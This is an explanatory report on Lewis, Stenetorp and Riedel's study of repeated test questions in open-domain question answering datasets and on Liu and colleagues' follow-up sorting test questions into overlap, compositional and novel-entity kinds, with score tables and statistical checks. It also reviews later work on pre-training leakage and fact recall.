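# Sebastian Riedel and Colleagues on Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering

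## Open-domain question answering and the 2020 study of repeated questions

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering short factual questions on any subject without being given a passage that contains the answer. For example, given only the real search query "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", a system should answer Jason Marsden. The task is useful for search engines and assistants, and researchers also use it to test how many facts a language system has learned and how reliably it can produce them.

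Researchers measure how well a system answers new questions by training it on one set of question-answer pairs and testing it on another. This works only if the test questions are new. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel checked three standard datasets and found that about 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set. In a follow-up, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (preprint 2021, conference volume 2022), Liu, Lewis and colleagues studied what makes new questions hard, separating those that recombine familiar parts from those that name an unfamiliar person, place or work.

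Sebastian Riedel is a co-author of both papers. The Register (2019) reported that Riedel led the London office of Facebook AI Research while also a professor at University College London, and both papers list those two affiliations. The computer-science bibliography dblp gives Riedel's current affiliation as Google DeepMind in its entry *Sebastian Riedel 0001*.

### How systems answer, and how researchers score them

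A closed-book system answers questions using only the information stored in its weights. Its developers take a language model already trained on a great deal of text, train it further on question-answer pairs, and then give it questions without any supporting text. The two relevant here are BART, a fairly small model, and T5-11B, which has 11 billion weights.

A retrieval-based system looks up stored text, or stored question-answer pairs, before it answers. Most have two components. The retriever picks passages likely to contain the answer from a large collection, usually Wikipedia, and the reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. The work is split this way because running the reader on millions of passages for every question would take too much computation, as Mao, He and colleagues (2020) note in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*.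 The retriever therefore limits the system's accuracy, since a reader that copies its answers from the text can only use the passages it receives.

Older retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) instead uses trained networks to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and ranks passages by the dot product of the two lists, so a relevant passage can rank first even if it shares few words with the question. DPR's reader then answers by copying a stretch of text from a passage. The reader in Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) uses 100 retrieved passages together to write an answer, which need not appear verbatim in any of them.

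Lewis and colleagues call the two families of systems "open-book" and "closed-book". Liu and colleagues call retrieval-based systems "non-parametric" and closed-book ones "parametric" (a network's parameters are its trained weights). In their introduction, Liu and colleagues mistakenly reverse the definitions, describing non-parametric systems as the ones with no access to outside knowledge. They define the terms correctly in Section 3.2 and follow those definitions in their results.

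The usual score is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to a gold answer, one the dataset counts as correct. The scoring program first makes minor corrections, such as removing punctuation and articles, but the measure is still strict. In *UnitedQA*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a system that got no credit for dating the last Harry Potter film to 2011, because the gold answer was 15 July 2011. Another answer, "65", was marked wrong because the gold answer was "65 years". They looked at 30 answers that exact match had marked wrong but on which two different kinds of reader agreed, and judged around 30% of them valid.

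Exact match therefore understates how often systems answer correctly. It may also slightly favour repeated questions, because a system that has memorized a training answer has also memorized its wording, such as whether a date includes the day. Neither paper tests for this effect, which would be too small to explain the gaps below.

### Three datasets with random splits

Lewis and colleagues worked with three datasets that most papers on the task used at the time. One was the open-domain version of Natural Questions, which keeps only the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words).

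| Dataset | Source of the questions | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google search logs | 79,168 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | 78,785 | 11,313 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 3,778 | 2,032 |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA also each have a development set of nearly 9,000 questions, which researchers use for tuning. WebQuestions has no development set, so researchers use part of its training set instead.

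Most people who typed the queries in Natural Questions did not know the answers, which paid annotators later marked in Wikipedia articles. But trivia writers start from the answer and often pack several clues into one sentence. TriviaQA's scoring is more generous because any alias of the right Wikipedia entity counts. It has an average of 13.7 gold answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions and 2.4 in WebQuestions. The answers in WebQuestions are entries in Freebase, a database of facts.

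For all three datasets, the builders pooled the question-answer pairs and split them at random into training and test sets, which is standard practice in machine learning. No question appears word for word in both sets. But people ask search engines the same thing in many wordings, and trivia sites reuse their material, so a random split puts some versions of a question in the training set and others in the test set.

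### Measuring the overlap

Lewis and colleagues measured two kinds of overlap. A test item has answer overlap if at least one of its gold answers, after clean-up, is also a gold answer in the training set, even if the training question is about something else. This is easy to compute, and the rates were 63.6% for Natural Questions, 71.7% for TriviaQA and 57.9% for WebQuestions. TriviaQA's higher rate comes partly from its long lists of aliases, which give every item more chances to match.

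Question overlap, the more serious kind, requires a training question that paraphrases the test question and has the same answer. Lewis and colleagues did not trust software to recognize paraphrases, so they had people do it, on a random sample of 1,000 items from each test set. For each item, they collected the training questions with a similar answer, meaning that the two shared a gold answer or that one answer contained the other. If there were more than 50, they kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. Three expert annotators then searched the list for a paraphrase. If no training question had a similar answer, they counted the item as non-overlapping without manual review.

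The annotators found a paraphrase for 32.5% of the Natural Questions sample, 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample and 27.5% of the WebQuestions sample. With 1,000 items, sampling error is about three points either way. The question about *A Goofy Movie* is one of the duplicates:

- Test question: "who plays max voice in a goofy movie"
- Training question: "who does max voice in a goofy movie"

Many of the duplicated questions in Natural Questions had more than one counterpart in the training set, 2.8 on average.

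To check how reliable these judgements are, two people independently annotated 100 of the items, and they agreed on 93%. Some of that agreement would be due to chance, since most items have no duplicate and two careless annotators would often both say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the chance agreement and dividing it by one minus the chance agreement, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.85, which is high for a judgement of this sort and implies a chance agreement of about 53%.

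In a separate check of 100 duplicate pairs, 81 had questions that differed by only a word or two. Another 14 took some skill at recognizing paraphrases, and five took real understanding. In one hard pair from TriviaQA, the test question asks on which North Sea island two saints lived, and the training question asks for an island that shares its name with a folk-rock band and has a monastery founded by one of the saints.

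Lewis and colleagues describe their rates as a tight lower bound because the annotators would miss any paraphrase outside the list of 50. But some WebQuestions pairs in their appendix suggest that the annotators were lenient on that dataset and also accepted questions that weren't duplicates. One pair matches a question about where Osama bin Laden was found and killed with one that asks in which country. Another matches the last time the Mets won the World Series with the time they won the pennant, which is a different title. The published examples from Natural Questions and TriviaQA are mostly much closer, so the figure of roughly a third for those two datasets looks sound.

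### What the scores look like after the split

With these labels, Lewis and colleagues divided each test set into three parts and scored systems on each. They obtained the published systems' answers from the developers and trained BART themselves. Lewis and Riedel had also co-authored one of the published systems, Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG), which combines DPR's retriever with a BART reader. The exact-match scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

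| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup, DPR question matching | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup, word matching | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

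T5-11B scores highest of the models on repeated questions, almost six points ahead of FiD. On questions with no overlap, it scores 9.4 to FiD's 34.5. The overall scores in the first column show FiD as moderately better, by about 15 points, but don't show that the order of the two reverses depending on whether the question is a repeat.

The overlap rates also allow a rough estimate of how much repeated questions contribute to each system's overall score. About 32.5% of the questions are repeats, and FiD scores 71.3 on them, so they supply about 23 of its 51.4 points, a little under half. Repeats supply about 25 of T5-11B's 36.6 points and about 22 of BART's 26.5, more than four fifths. Lewis and colleagues write that overlapping test data contribute the bulk of every system's performance, but for FiD this is true only if one also counts new questions whose answers occur in training.

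The gap between repeated and non-overlapping questions is 37 points for FiD, 68 for T5-11B and 67 for BART. The preprint's abstract gives a mean gap of 63 points, which Lewis and colleagues changed to 61 in the version published in 2021. Averaging every entry in the preprint's table, over all three datasets, gives about 60, or about 56 without the two lookups. Because the systems differ so much, their individual scores are a better guide than the mean.

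Lewis and colleagues note that part of the drop comes from harder questions rather than memorization. Common answers such as countries, small numbers and famous people tend to occur somewhere in a training set of 79,000 questions, so the questions in the last column have rarer answers. Those would be harder even for a system that had never seen the training questions. T5-11B's developers also trained it on the development set, about 10% more data, which the overlap analysis left out, so a few of its "new" questions may have overlapped with its training data.

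The weakness of closed-book systems also varies by dataset. On the no-overlap questions in WebQuestions, T5-11B scores 22.0, level with DPR at 22.2 and slightly above RAG at 21.1. This is probably because WebQuestions has fewer than 4,000 training questions. Many well-known answers, such as Queen Victoria and Brasília, never appear in them, and a large model can have learned those answers from its earlier training on general text. BART cannot do the same and scores 1.6 on these questions.

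### A lookup that does as well as a trained model

The last two rows of the table show programs that barely qualify as question-answering systems. Given a test question, each program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. One measures similarity by shared words and requires no training. The other uses the network that DPR applies to questions and ranks training questions by dot product. Neither uses Wikipedia, and neither can return an answer that is not in the training set, so both score zero in the last column.

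The lookup that uses DPR's network scores 26.7 on Natural Questions and BART scores 26.5, a difference of about seven questions out of 3,610 that is best treated as a tie. The lookup scores higher on TriviaQA, 28.9 to 26.7, and BART scores higher on WebQuestions, 27.4 to 26.4. The word-matching lookup scores below BART on all three datasets. The abstract's claim that "simple nearest-neighbor models" outperform BART is therefore accurate for one of the two lookups on two of the three datasets.

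The tie matters because the lookup can earn its 26.7 points on Natural Questions only by recognizing old questions or through a few lucky matches. BART is a full language model and scores no higher, so its overall score is no evidence that it has learned to answer questions in general. The separate columns show that BART does generalize, but very little. The study's description of BART as incapable of producing answers it did not see in training is slightly too strong, since BART scores 0.8 on questions that require such answers. It also beats the lookup by 10.2 to 7.0 on new questions with familiar answers.

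On the repeated questions, which make up a third of the test, the lookup does at least as well as DPR, a system that searches Wikipedia for answers. The two tie on those in Natural Questions, and the lookup scores higher on those in TriviaQA (81.5 to 80.4) and WebQuestions (78.8 to 74.1).

### Later use of the splits, and overlap in 2026

Lewis and colleagues won the award for best short paper at the conference that published the study in 2021, and other groups began to report scores on the same splits. Mao and colleagues had built a retriever that uses a language model to write likely context for a question, such as a possible answer or the title of a relevant page, and adds it to the search query. Combined with DPR and a reader that generates its answers, it scored 45.3 on Natural Questions, just above RAG's 44.5. It was 2.2 points better than RAG where nothing overlapped but 2.8 points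 worse on repeated questions.

Cheng and colleagues used the splits to compare a reader that copies its answers with one that generates them. The two scored about the same overall on Natural Questions, at 51.8 and 52.3, but the copying reader scored higher on questions with no overlap, at 37.6 to 34.0. They conclude that the copying reader generalizes better on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their TriviaQA figures do not support this, since the copying reader scores 44.3 there and the generating one 44.5.

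Natural Questions and TriviaQA are still used, now to test search agents, language models that write their own search queries, often several in a row, before answering. In *Dr. Free* (September 2026), Qian, Liang and colleagues train such an agent on questions that a model generates. To check that leaked test questions didn't explain their results, they compared their training data with the 51,713 test questions of seven benchmarks. They did the same with the 169,615 training examples of Search-R1, an earlier agent whose training questions came with ready-made answers. For Search-R1 they found 1,108 similar question-answer pairs, or 2.1% of the test questions, and 14 exact question matches. For their own data they found 25 similar pairs and no exact matches.

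So the problem has not gone away, but 2.1% does not mean that it has shrunk from 30%. Qian and colleagues counted with a program. A pair qualified if the questions shared an answer and had a word-set similarity of at least 0.6, that is, if the number of distinct words in both questions was at least 60% of the number of distinct words in either. The *Goofy Movie* pair passes easily, with seven shared words out of nine. But Lewis and colleagues also print this pair from Natural Questions, whose answer is Francisco Pizarro:

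- Test question: "who led the conquest of the incas in south america"
- Training question: "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru"

The two questions share only "who", "the" and "in", three of fourteen distinct words, for a similarity of 0.21. A human annotator sees at once that they ask for the same fact, but the program would discard them. Lewis and colleagues print five randomly chosen pairs, including this one, and a second also falls well short of the threshold. The problem is worst for short questions. If two questions of seven different words each differ in only two words, they share five of nine distinct words, and their similarity of 0.56 is too low to count.

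The program also counts some different questions as repeats. When Qian and colleagues read the 25 pairs from their own data, they found that only four asked for the same fact. They don't report reading the 1,108 pairs from Search-R1, so some of those are probably different questions with similar wording and the same answer. The 2.1% is also an average over seven benchmarks, so the rate on one of them could be high. To get a figure comparable with the 2020 rates, someone would have to sample questions from each benchmark, gather the training questions with matching answers, and read them.

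## How test questions were sorted into three kinds

Lewis and colleagues had sorted new questions only by whether their answers also occur in training, which did not explain what makes the questions themselves hard. How common an answer is doesn't determine how unfamiliar the question is. For example, a question with a common answer can be about something no training question mentions. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the questions by what they contain, drawing on research into systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts.

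### Known parts in new combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, explain the idea with an invented verb. A person who learns what "to dax" means immediately understands "dax twice". To see whether neural networks could do the same, they wrote a small language of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", and trained networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. In another experiment, the training commands included all the combinations of the other verbs but only "jump" by itself, and the test commands were combinations with "jump". The best network got 1.2% right. The random split didn't reveal this weakness because the parts of its test commands had appeared in many similar training commands.

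In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues applied the idea to questions, calling the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test question "Who produced Inception?" then contains only familiar atoms, but in a new compound. For a fair test, they argue, atoms should be about as frequent in the test set as in training, while the compounds should differ as much as possible. They could arrange this because a program had generated all 239,357 of their questions from rules, so they knew which atoms and compounds each one contained.

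Because Liu and colleagues worked with questions people had written, they needed software to find the parts. They also kept the existing random splits and labelled the test questions, so they did not control how often each atom occurs.

### Splitting a question into atoms

The procedure begins with semantic role labelling, in which a program finds the verb of a sentence and the phrases that belong to it, such as who acts and on what. The question word is easy to find, since it is nearly always a word like "who" or "when". An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to Wikipedia articles, then picks out the Wikipedia entities. Any phrases that remain become "other arguments". One of the paper's examples, "Who is the owner of Reading Football Club?", has all four kinds of atom:

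- Question word: who
- Verb: is
- Wikipedia entity: Reading Football Club
- Other argument: owner

Many questions lack one or more of these. "When did United States enter World War I?" has two entities but no other argument. A query that begins "Cast of" and then names a television series has no question word or verb.

The programs make mistakes that affect the sorting. In a question about who sings "Every Light in the House Is On", the linker missed the song title, so the title was classed as an "other argument" instead of an entity. When this happens to an unfamiliar song title, it isn't counted as an unfamiliar entity.

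### The three definitions

Let S(q) be the set of atoms in question q, and let C be the set of all atoms in the training questions.

- **Overlap question:** some training question q′ contains all the atoms of q, so S(q) ⊆ S(q′).
- **Compositional question:** several training questions together contain all the atoms of q, so S(q) ⊆ S(q′₁) ∪ … ∪ S(q′ₖ), but no single training question does.
- **Novel-entity question:** at least one atom of q occurs in no training question, so there is an s in S(q) that is not in C.

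The Natural Questions test question "Where does patience is a virtue come from", split by hand for this report, has the atoms "where", "come" and "patience is a virtue". The training question "Where did the saying patience is a virtue come from" contains all three, plus "saying", so the test question is an overlap question.

The test question "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is about the television series *Scandal*. A training question about another series, *Fairy Tail*, contains all of its atoms except *Scandal*, which appears in a different training question. The test question is therefore compositional. "Who wrote the song the glory of love" is a novel-entity question because no training question names that song.

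The overlap formula doesn't work well by itself. It ignores the order of the atoms, so "who beat Arsenal" and "who did Arsenal beat" would count as the same question. It also misses obvious repeats. Liu and colleagues count "who got the first nobel prize in physics" as a repeat of the training question "who won the first nobel prize in physics", although "got" doesn't occur in the training question.

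In practice, Riedel and his colleagues looked for overlap candidates among training questions that had the same answer as the test question, or an answer contained in the test question's answer. The two questions also had to name the same Wikipedia entities and be similar enough in wording. The researchers then checked the remaining test questions for familiar atoms and unfamiliar entities.

### The annotators' check and the final counts

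Four expert annotators compared each candidate with the training questions most similar to it in spelling or wording. They accepted the Nobel Prize question as an overlap. They rejected "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" from the compositional category because the training set already contained "what is the rate of corporation tax in uk". For novel-entity candidates, they also checked that the name was a real Wikipedia entity and that it didn't appear in training in a slightly different form. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

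| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap questions | 837 | 458 | 501 |
| Compositional questions | 1,105 | 475 | 512 |
| Novel-entity questions | 597 | 456 | 640 |
| Share of examined questions placed in a group | 70.3% | 69.5% | 81.3% |

They examined a random sample of 2,000 test questions from TriviaQA and the full test sets of the other two datasets. The groups are large enough for useful comparisons, but a score on the smallest group (456 questions) has a sampling error of up to about five points either way.

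### Questions that fit none of the groups

About 30% of the test questions in Natural Questions fit none of the three groups. Some have faulty data. For example, the test set gives Tennessee as the place where Dolly Parton grew up, but the training set gives Sevierville for almost the same question.

Other questions are missing because the formula for novel-entity questions differs from the rule that Liu and colleagues applied. The formula accepts any unseen atom, but their text and their instructions to annotators require an unseen entity. If a question's only unseen atom is "fourth movie", which counts as an "other argument" rather than an entity, it isn't a novel-entity question. It isn't compositional either, because all the atoms in a compositional question must have been seen. The question is therefore left out, even if "movie" occurs in training.

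*Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) uses a scheme similar to Liu and colleagues' for questions over knowledge bases, which store facts as entities joined by named relations. It has three levels: questions like those in training, new combinations of familiar relations and categories, and questions that involve an unfamiliar relation or category. The levels don't depend on which entities a question names. A question about where an obscure hotel chain is located is therefore treated like any other location question if the training questions cover locations, whereas Liu and colleagues would put it in the novel-entity group if no training question names the chain.

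Half of Gu and colleagues' test questions come from subject areas absent from training. In an ordinary question, an unfamiliar relation would tend to appear as an unfamiliar verb or other argument, and Liu and colleagues exclude questions with these. Their scheme doesn't need a database schema, the list of relations and categories that a knowledge base uses, so it can handle questions whose answers are in ordinary text. But it is of little use for studying questions that ask for an unfamiliar kind of fact.

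The overlap group is also narrower than in the earlier study, because Liu and colleagues accepted only superficial paraphrases. They excluded a question about who played Mark in *The Rifleman*, although the training set has one about who played the boy, because recognizing the repeat requires knowing that Mark is the boy. The group contains 23% of the Natural Questions test set, compared with the 32.5% that Lewis and colleagues found in their sample.

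This explains most of the difference. Counting only the duplicates that differed by a word or two would lower the 2020 rate to about 26%. Sampling error or the automatic search could account for the rest. Some harder paraphrases may also have ended up among the compositional questions, since annotators compared those candidates only with training questions that shared many of their words.

The sorting also ignores degrees of familiarity, since an atom counts as familiar whether it occurs in one training question or a thousand. When Lake and Baroni added eight different combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

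In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) made over a hundred versions of Lake and Baroni's commands and found that networks handled new combinations better when the training data had more ways of building each type of phrase. They note that this conflicts with the view of Keysers and colleagues that a test is harder the more its combinations differ from those in training. Two compositional questions can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how varied the training examples of their parts were.

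Liu and colleagues concede that the atoms in short questions, such as question words, verbs and other arguments, depend on each other, whereas Keysers and colleagues intended theirs to be independent. Liu and colleagues prefer to treat these atoms as a single question pattern. They also point out that a novel-entity question is a new combination too. Comparing the two groups of new questions therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of an unfamiliar combination.

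### New to which training data?

All three labels are based on comparing a test question with the training question-answer pairs, so they depend on how many pairs there are. In Natural Questions, 17% of the test questions are in the novel-entity group. In WebQuestions, which has a much smaller training set, the figure is 31%, including a question about the tennis player Andy Murray. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the novel entities in WebQuestions are common and that a larger training set would probably have included them.

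The language models inside these systems, including the readers of RAG and FiD, had also been trained on general text beforehand, a stage called pre-training. T5-11B was trained for another 100,000 steps to fill in names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences, as Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) describe in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. Its training text therefore probably mentioned many of the "novel" entities, all of which have Wikipedia articles.

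A supposedly new combination may also have appeared in a model's pre-training data, a problem that Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Familiar words can help too. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pre-trained models did much worse on tests of new combinations when researchers replaced words with ones absent from pre-training, while models without pre-training did not.

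This matters even more for current language models, which often answer such questions without training on the datasets' question-answer pairs. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models this way on TriviaQA. The models' pre-training text is public, so the researchers could count the documents that contained pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. The larger models answered more accurately when such pairs were more common. The researchers found no long runs of words shared by the pre-training text and the test questions, so copied questions are an unlikely explanation.

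They then estimated how likely each answer phrase was, given its question phrase, by dividing the number of documents with both phrases by the number with the question phrase. In one version of the test, the rank correlation between these estimates and the models' own probabilities was above 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Of the four tasks they studied, which included translation and mathematics, TriviaQA had the strongest link to pre-training text, and only its link grew with model size. A correlation doesn't prove that the models learned the answers from these documents, since well-known facts may be easier for other reasons. But a separate estimate of how individual documents affected training also found the largest influence on TriviaQA for the biggest model.

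In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) sorted the Natural Questions test set by whether a model's pre-training data contained the answers. For each question, they searched the 97 million documents used to pre-train a family of small models called nanochat, looked for the gold answer in the top 100 results, and used a language model to check that the passage answered the question. They found support for 66.2% of the questions. Without access to documents, a model with 1.9 billion weights answered about 20% of the supported questions and 0.8% of the others. Because this sorting covers the same test set, researchers could combine it with the 2022 labels to count how many of the 597 novel-entity questions have answers that are missing from a given model's pre-training data.

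## What six systems scored on each kind of question

On Natural Questions, FiD scored 53.1 overall, the highest of the six systems. It scored 78.9 on overlap questions, 47.7 on novel-entity questions, which name something absent from the training questions, and 40.0 on compositional questions, which combine familiar parts in a new way. Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval-based systems handle new entities comparatively well but struggle with new combinations. Closed-book systems do badly on both, and slightly worse on new entities.

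### The systems and their scores

Four of the six systems are retrieval-based (RAG, FiD, DPR and RePAQ), and two are closed-book (T5-11B and BART). All but RePAQ also appeared in the 2020 study. RePAQ searches 65 million computer-generated question-answer pairs for the one most relevant to the question and returns its answer. It works like the 2020 study's lookups, but on a far larger scale. All four of the 2022 paper's authors had helped develop RePAQ. In the table, NQ stands for Natural Questions and TQA for TriviaQA. T5-11B has no TriviaQA result.

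| System | NQ, all | NQ, overlap | NQ, compositional | NQ, novel entity | TQA, all | TQA, overlap | TQA, compositional | TQA, novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| RePAQ | 47.3 | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 52.1 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 57.9 | 82.3 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
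| T5-11B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 | – | – | – | – |
| BART | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

FiD's overall score on Natural Questions is 1.7 points higher than in the 2020 study, probably because the two studies used different versions of FiD. The other systems that appear in both studies have the same overall scores in each.

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report that the strongest system, FiD, scores 13.1 points lower on compositional questions in Natural Questions than it does overall, and 5.4 points lower on novel-entity questions. But the overall score includes the overlap questions, which raise it. Compared with its score on overlap questions, FiD drops 38.9 points on compositional questions and 31.1 on novel-entity questions. On TriviaQA, the reported drops of 9.6 and 1.5 points become 32.3 and 24.2. The drop from the overall score also depends on how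 many overlap questions the test set contains. If someone removed half of them, FiD's overall score would fall and the drops would shrink, although FiD would be no better at answering new questions.

The overall score also covers the 1,071 questions in Natural Questions that fit none of the three groups. The scores and group sizes imply that FiD answered about half of these correctly and BART about 22%. Since BART answered only 5% of the compositional and novel-entity questions correctly, some of the leftover questions were probably rewordings of training questions. If BART did as well on these rewordings as on the overlap group, they would make up about a quarter of the leftover questions. Adding them to the overlap group would bring it to about 30% of the test set, close to the 32.5% that Lewis and colleagues found by hand.

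### Do all retrieval-based systems struggle with new combinations?

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with average drops from the overall score. For retrieval-based systems, they report drops of 14.2 points on compositional questions and 6.5 on novel-entity questions in Natural Questions, and 10.2 and 3.1 in TriviaQA. These averages match the table only if they include RAG, FiD and DPR but not RePAQ, and the paper doesn't mention leaving RePAQ out. Including it lowers the compositional averages slightly, to 13.9 and 9.9, but raises the novel-entity averages to 7.5 on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA, the latter nearly double the published 3.1.

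Unlike the other three retrieval systems, RePAQ does poorly on questions about novel entities. On Natural Questions, it scores 10.4 points lower on these questions than overall. On TriviaQA, it scores lower on them (38.4) than on compositional questions (43.0). This may be because RePAQ needs a stored question about the right entity, whereas the other three can use any passage that mentions it. Even so, RePAQ beats RAG and DPR on compositional questions in Natural Questions, so Liu and colleagues see storing and retrieving questions as a workable way to generalize.

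Some of the differences between the two groups of new questions are small enough to be chance. The standard error of the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, from samples of n₁ and n₂ questions, is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. FiD correctly answered 40.0% of 1,105 compositional questions and 47.7% of 597 novel-entity questions, a difference of 7.7 points with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points.

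The next table shows the same calculation for every system. Each entry is the novel-entity score minus the compositional score, so a positive number means new combinations were harder than novel entities.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 7.7 ± 4.9 | 8.1 ± 6.2 | – |
| RAG | 7.3 ± 4.7 | 0.2 ± 6.4 | −1.5 ± 5.5 |
| DPR | 8.0 ± 4.6 | 12.9 ± 6.4 | 0.2 ± 5.4 |
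| RePAQ | 2.6 ± 4.8 | −4.6 ± 6.3 | – |
| T5-11B | −4.9 ± 3.5 | – | −9.6 ± 5.4 |
| BART | −2.5 ± 2.0 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | −4.5 ± 3.7 |

New combinations were harder by more than the margin of error in five of the ten results for retrieval-based systems: FiD, RAG and DPR on Natural Questions, and FiD and DPR on TriviaQA. RAG shows almost no difference on TriviaQA, and RePAQ shows no clear difference on either dataset.

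On WebQuestions, RAG scores 33.4 on compositional questions and 31.9 on novel-entity questions, and DPR scores 31.1 and 31.3. Liu and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the small training set, which makes many well-known names count as novel. If they are right, the two groups contain much the same sort of question.

The conclusion therefore holds for systems that read passages, most clearly on Natural Questions, but not for retrieval-based systems in general. "Comparatively well" could also mislead, since even FiD gets more than half of the novel-entity questions in Natural Questions wrong.

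### Closed-book systems and rare names

T5-11B scores highest on overlap questions in Natural Questions, at 81.5, but falls to 17.5 on compositional questions and 12.6 on novel-entity questions. BART falls from 76.3 to 5.9 and 3.4. T5-11B does much better on WebQuestions, where it scores 35.4 on compositional questions, slightly above RAG and DPR, and 25.8 on novel-entity questions, below both.

Liu and colleagues suggest that closed-book systems don't know enough about unfamiliar entities and often fall back on answers from similar-looking training questions. They report that 63.2% of T5-11B's answers to compositional questions in Natural Questions, and 53.3% of its answers to novel-entity questions, also occur in the training data. But in the 2020 study, 63.6% of test items had a gold answer that was also a training answer, and 32.5% were repeats. About 46% of the non-repeated questions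 therefore had a gold answer seen in training. Even a perfect system would give training answers to those questions, so the two percentages are weaker evidence of copying than they seem.

An entity's popularity probably matters more than whether it appears in the training questions. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this by asking ten language models roughly 14,000 questions made from a database of facts. They measured popularity by monthly views of the entity's Wikipedia page and did not train the models on question-answer pairs. The models were more accurate on popular entities for almost every type of question.

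Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the largest, a version of GPT-3, 19%. When Mallen and colleagues gave a model with 2.7 billion weights a single retrieved passage, it scored higher on these questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval. For popular entities, a retrieved passage sometimes led the larger models to wrong answers. These findings fit the 2022 results, because a name that appears in none of the 79,000 training questions is likely to be fairly obscure.

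Current models store far more rare facts but still have trouble producing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

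By these measures, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Some of the gap arises because a model had to pass all four questions about a fact to count as knowing it. But popularity changed storage by only a few points, while it often changed recall by more than 25. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The old weakness on obscure entities has therefore become largely a problem of recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

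### Chaining two facts

Much of the newer research on how models combine knowledge concerns a different skill, chaining facts. The compositional question about the next *Scandal* episode requires only one fact, even though its parts are in a new combination. A two-step question requires two facts, and the model needs the first to find the second. For example, to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. A model could be good at understanding new combinations of words and still be bad at chaining facts, so the results below don't update the compositional scores. They do show how flexibly models can use the facts in their weights.

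Researchers usually test this skill by making the model answer immediately, because a model that can write out its reasoning can turn the problem into two ordinary questions. Riedel co-authored two such studies. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked inside models for signs that the models identify the middle entity, such as Stevie Wonder, and then use it.

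In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured how often models answer questions by chaining facts. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because its training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together. To prevent this, the team excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models chained the facts in 80% of cases when the middle step was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

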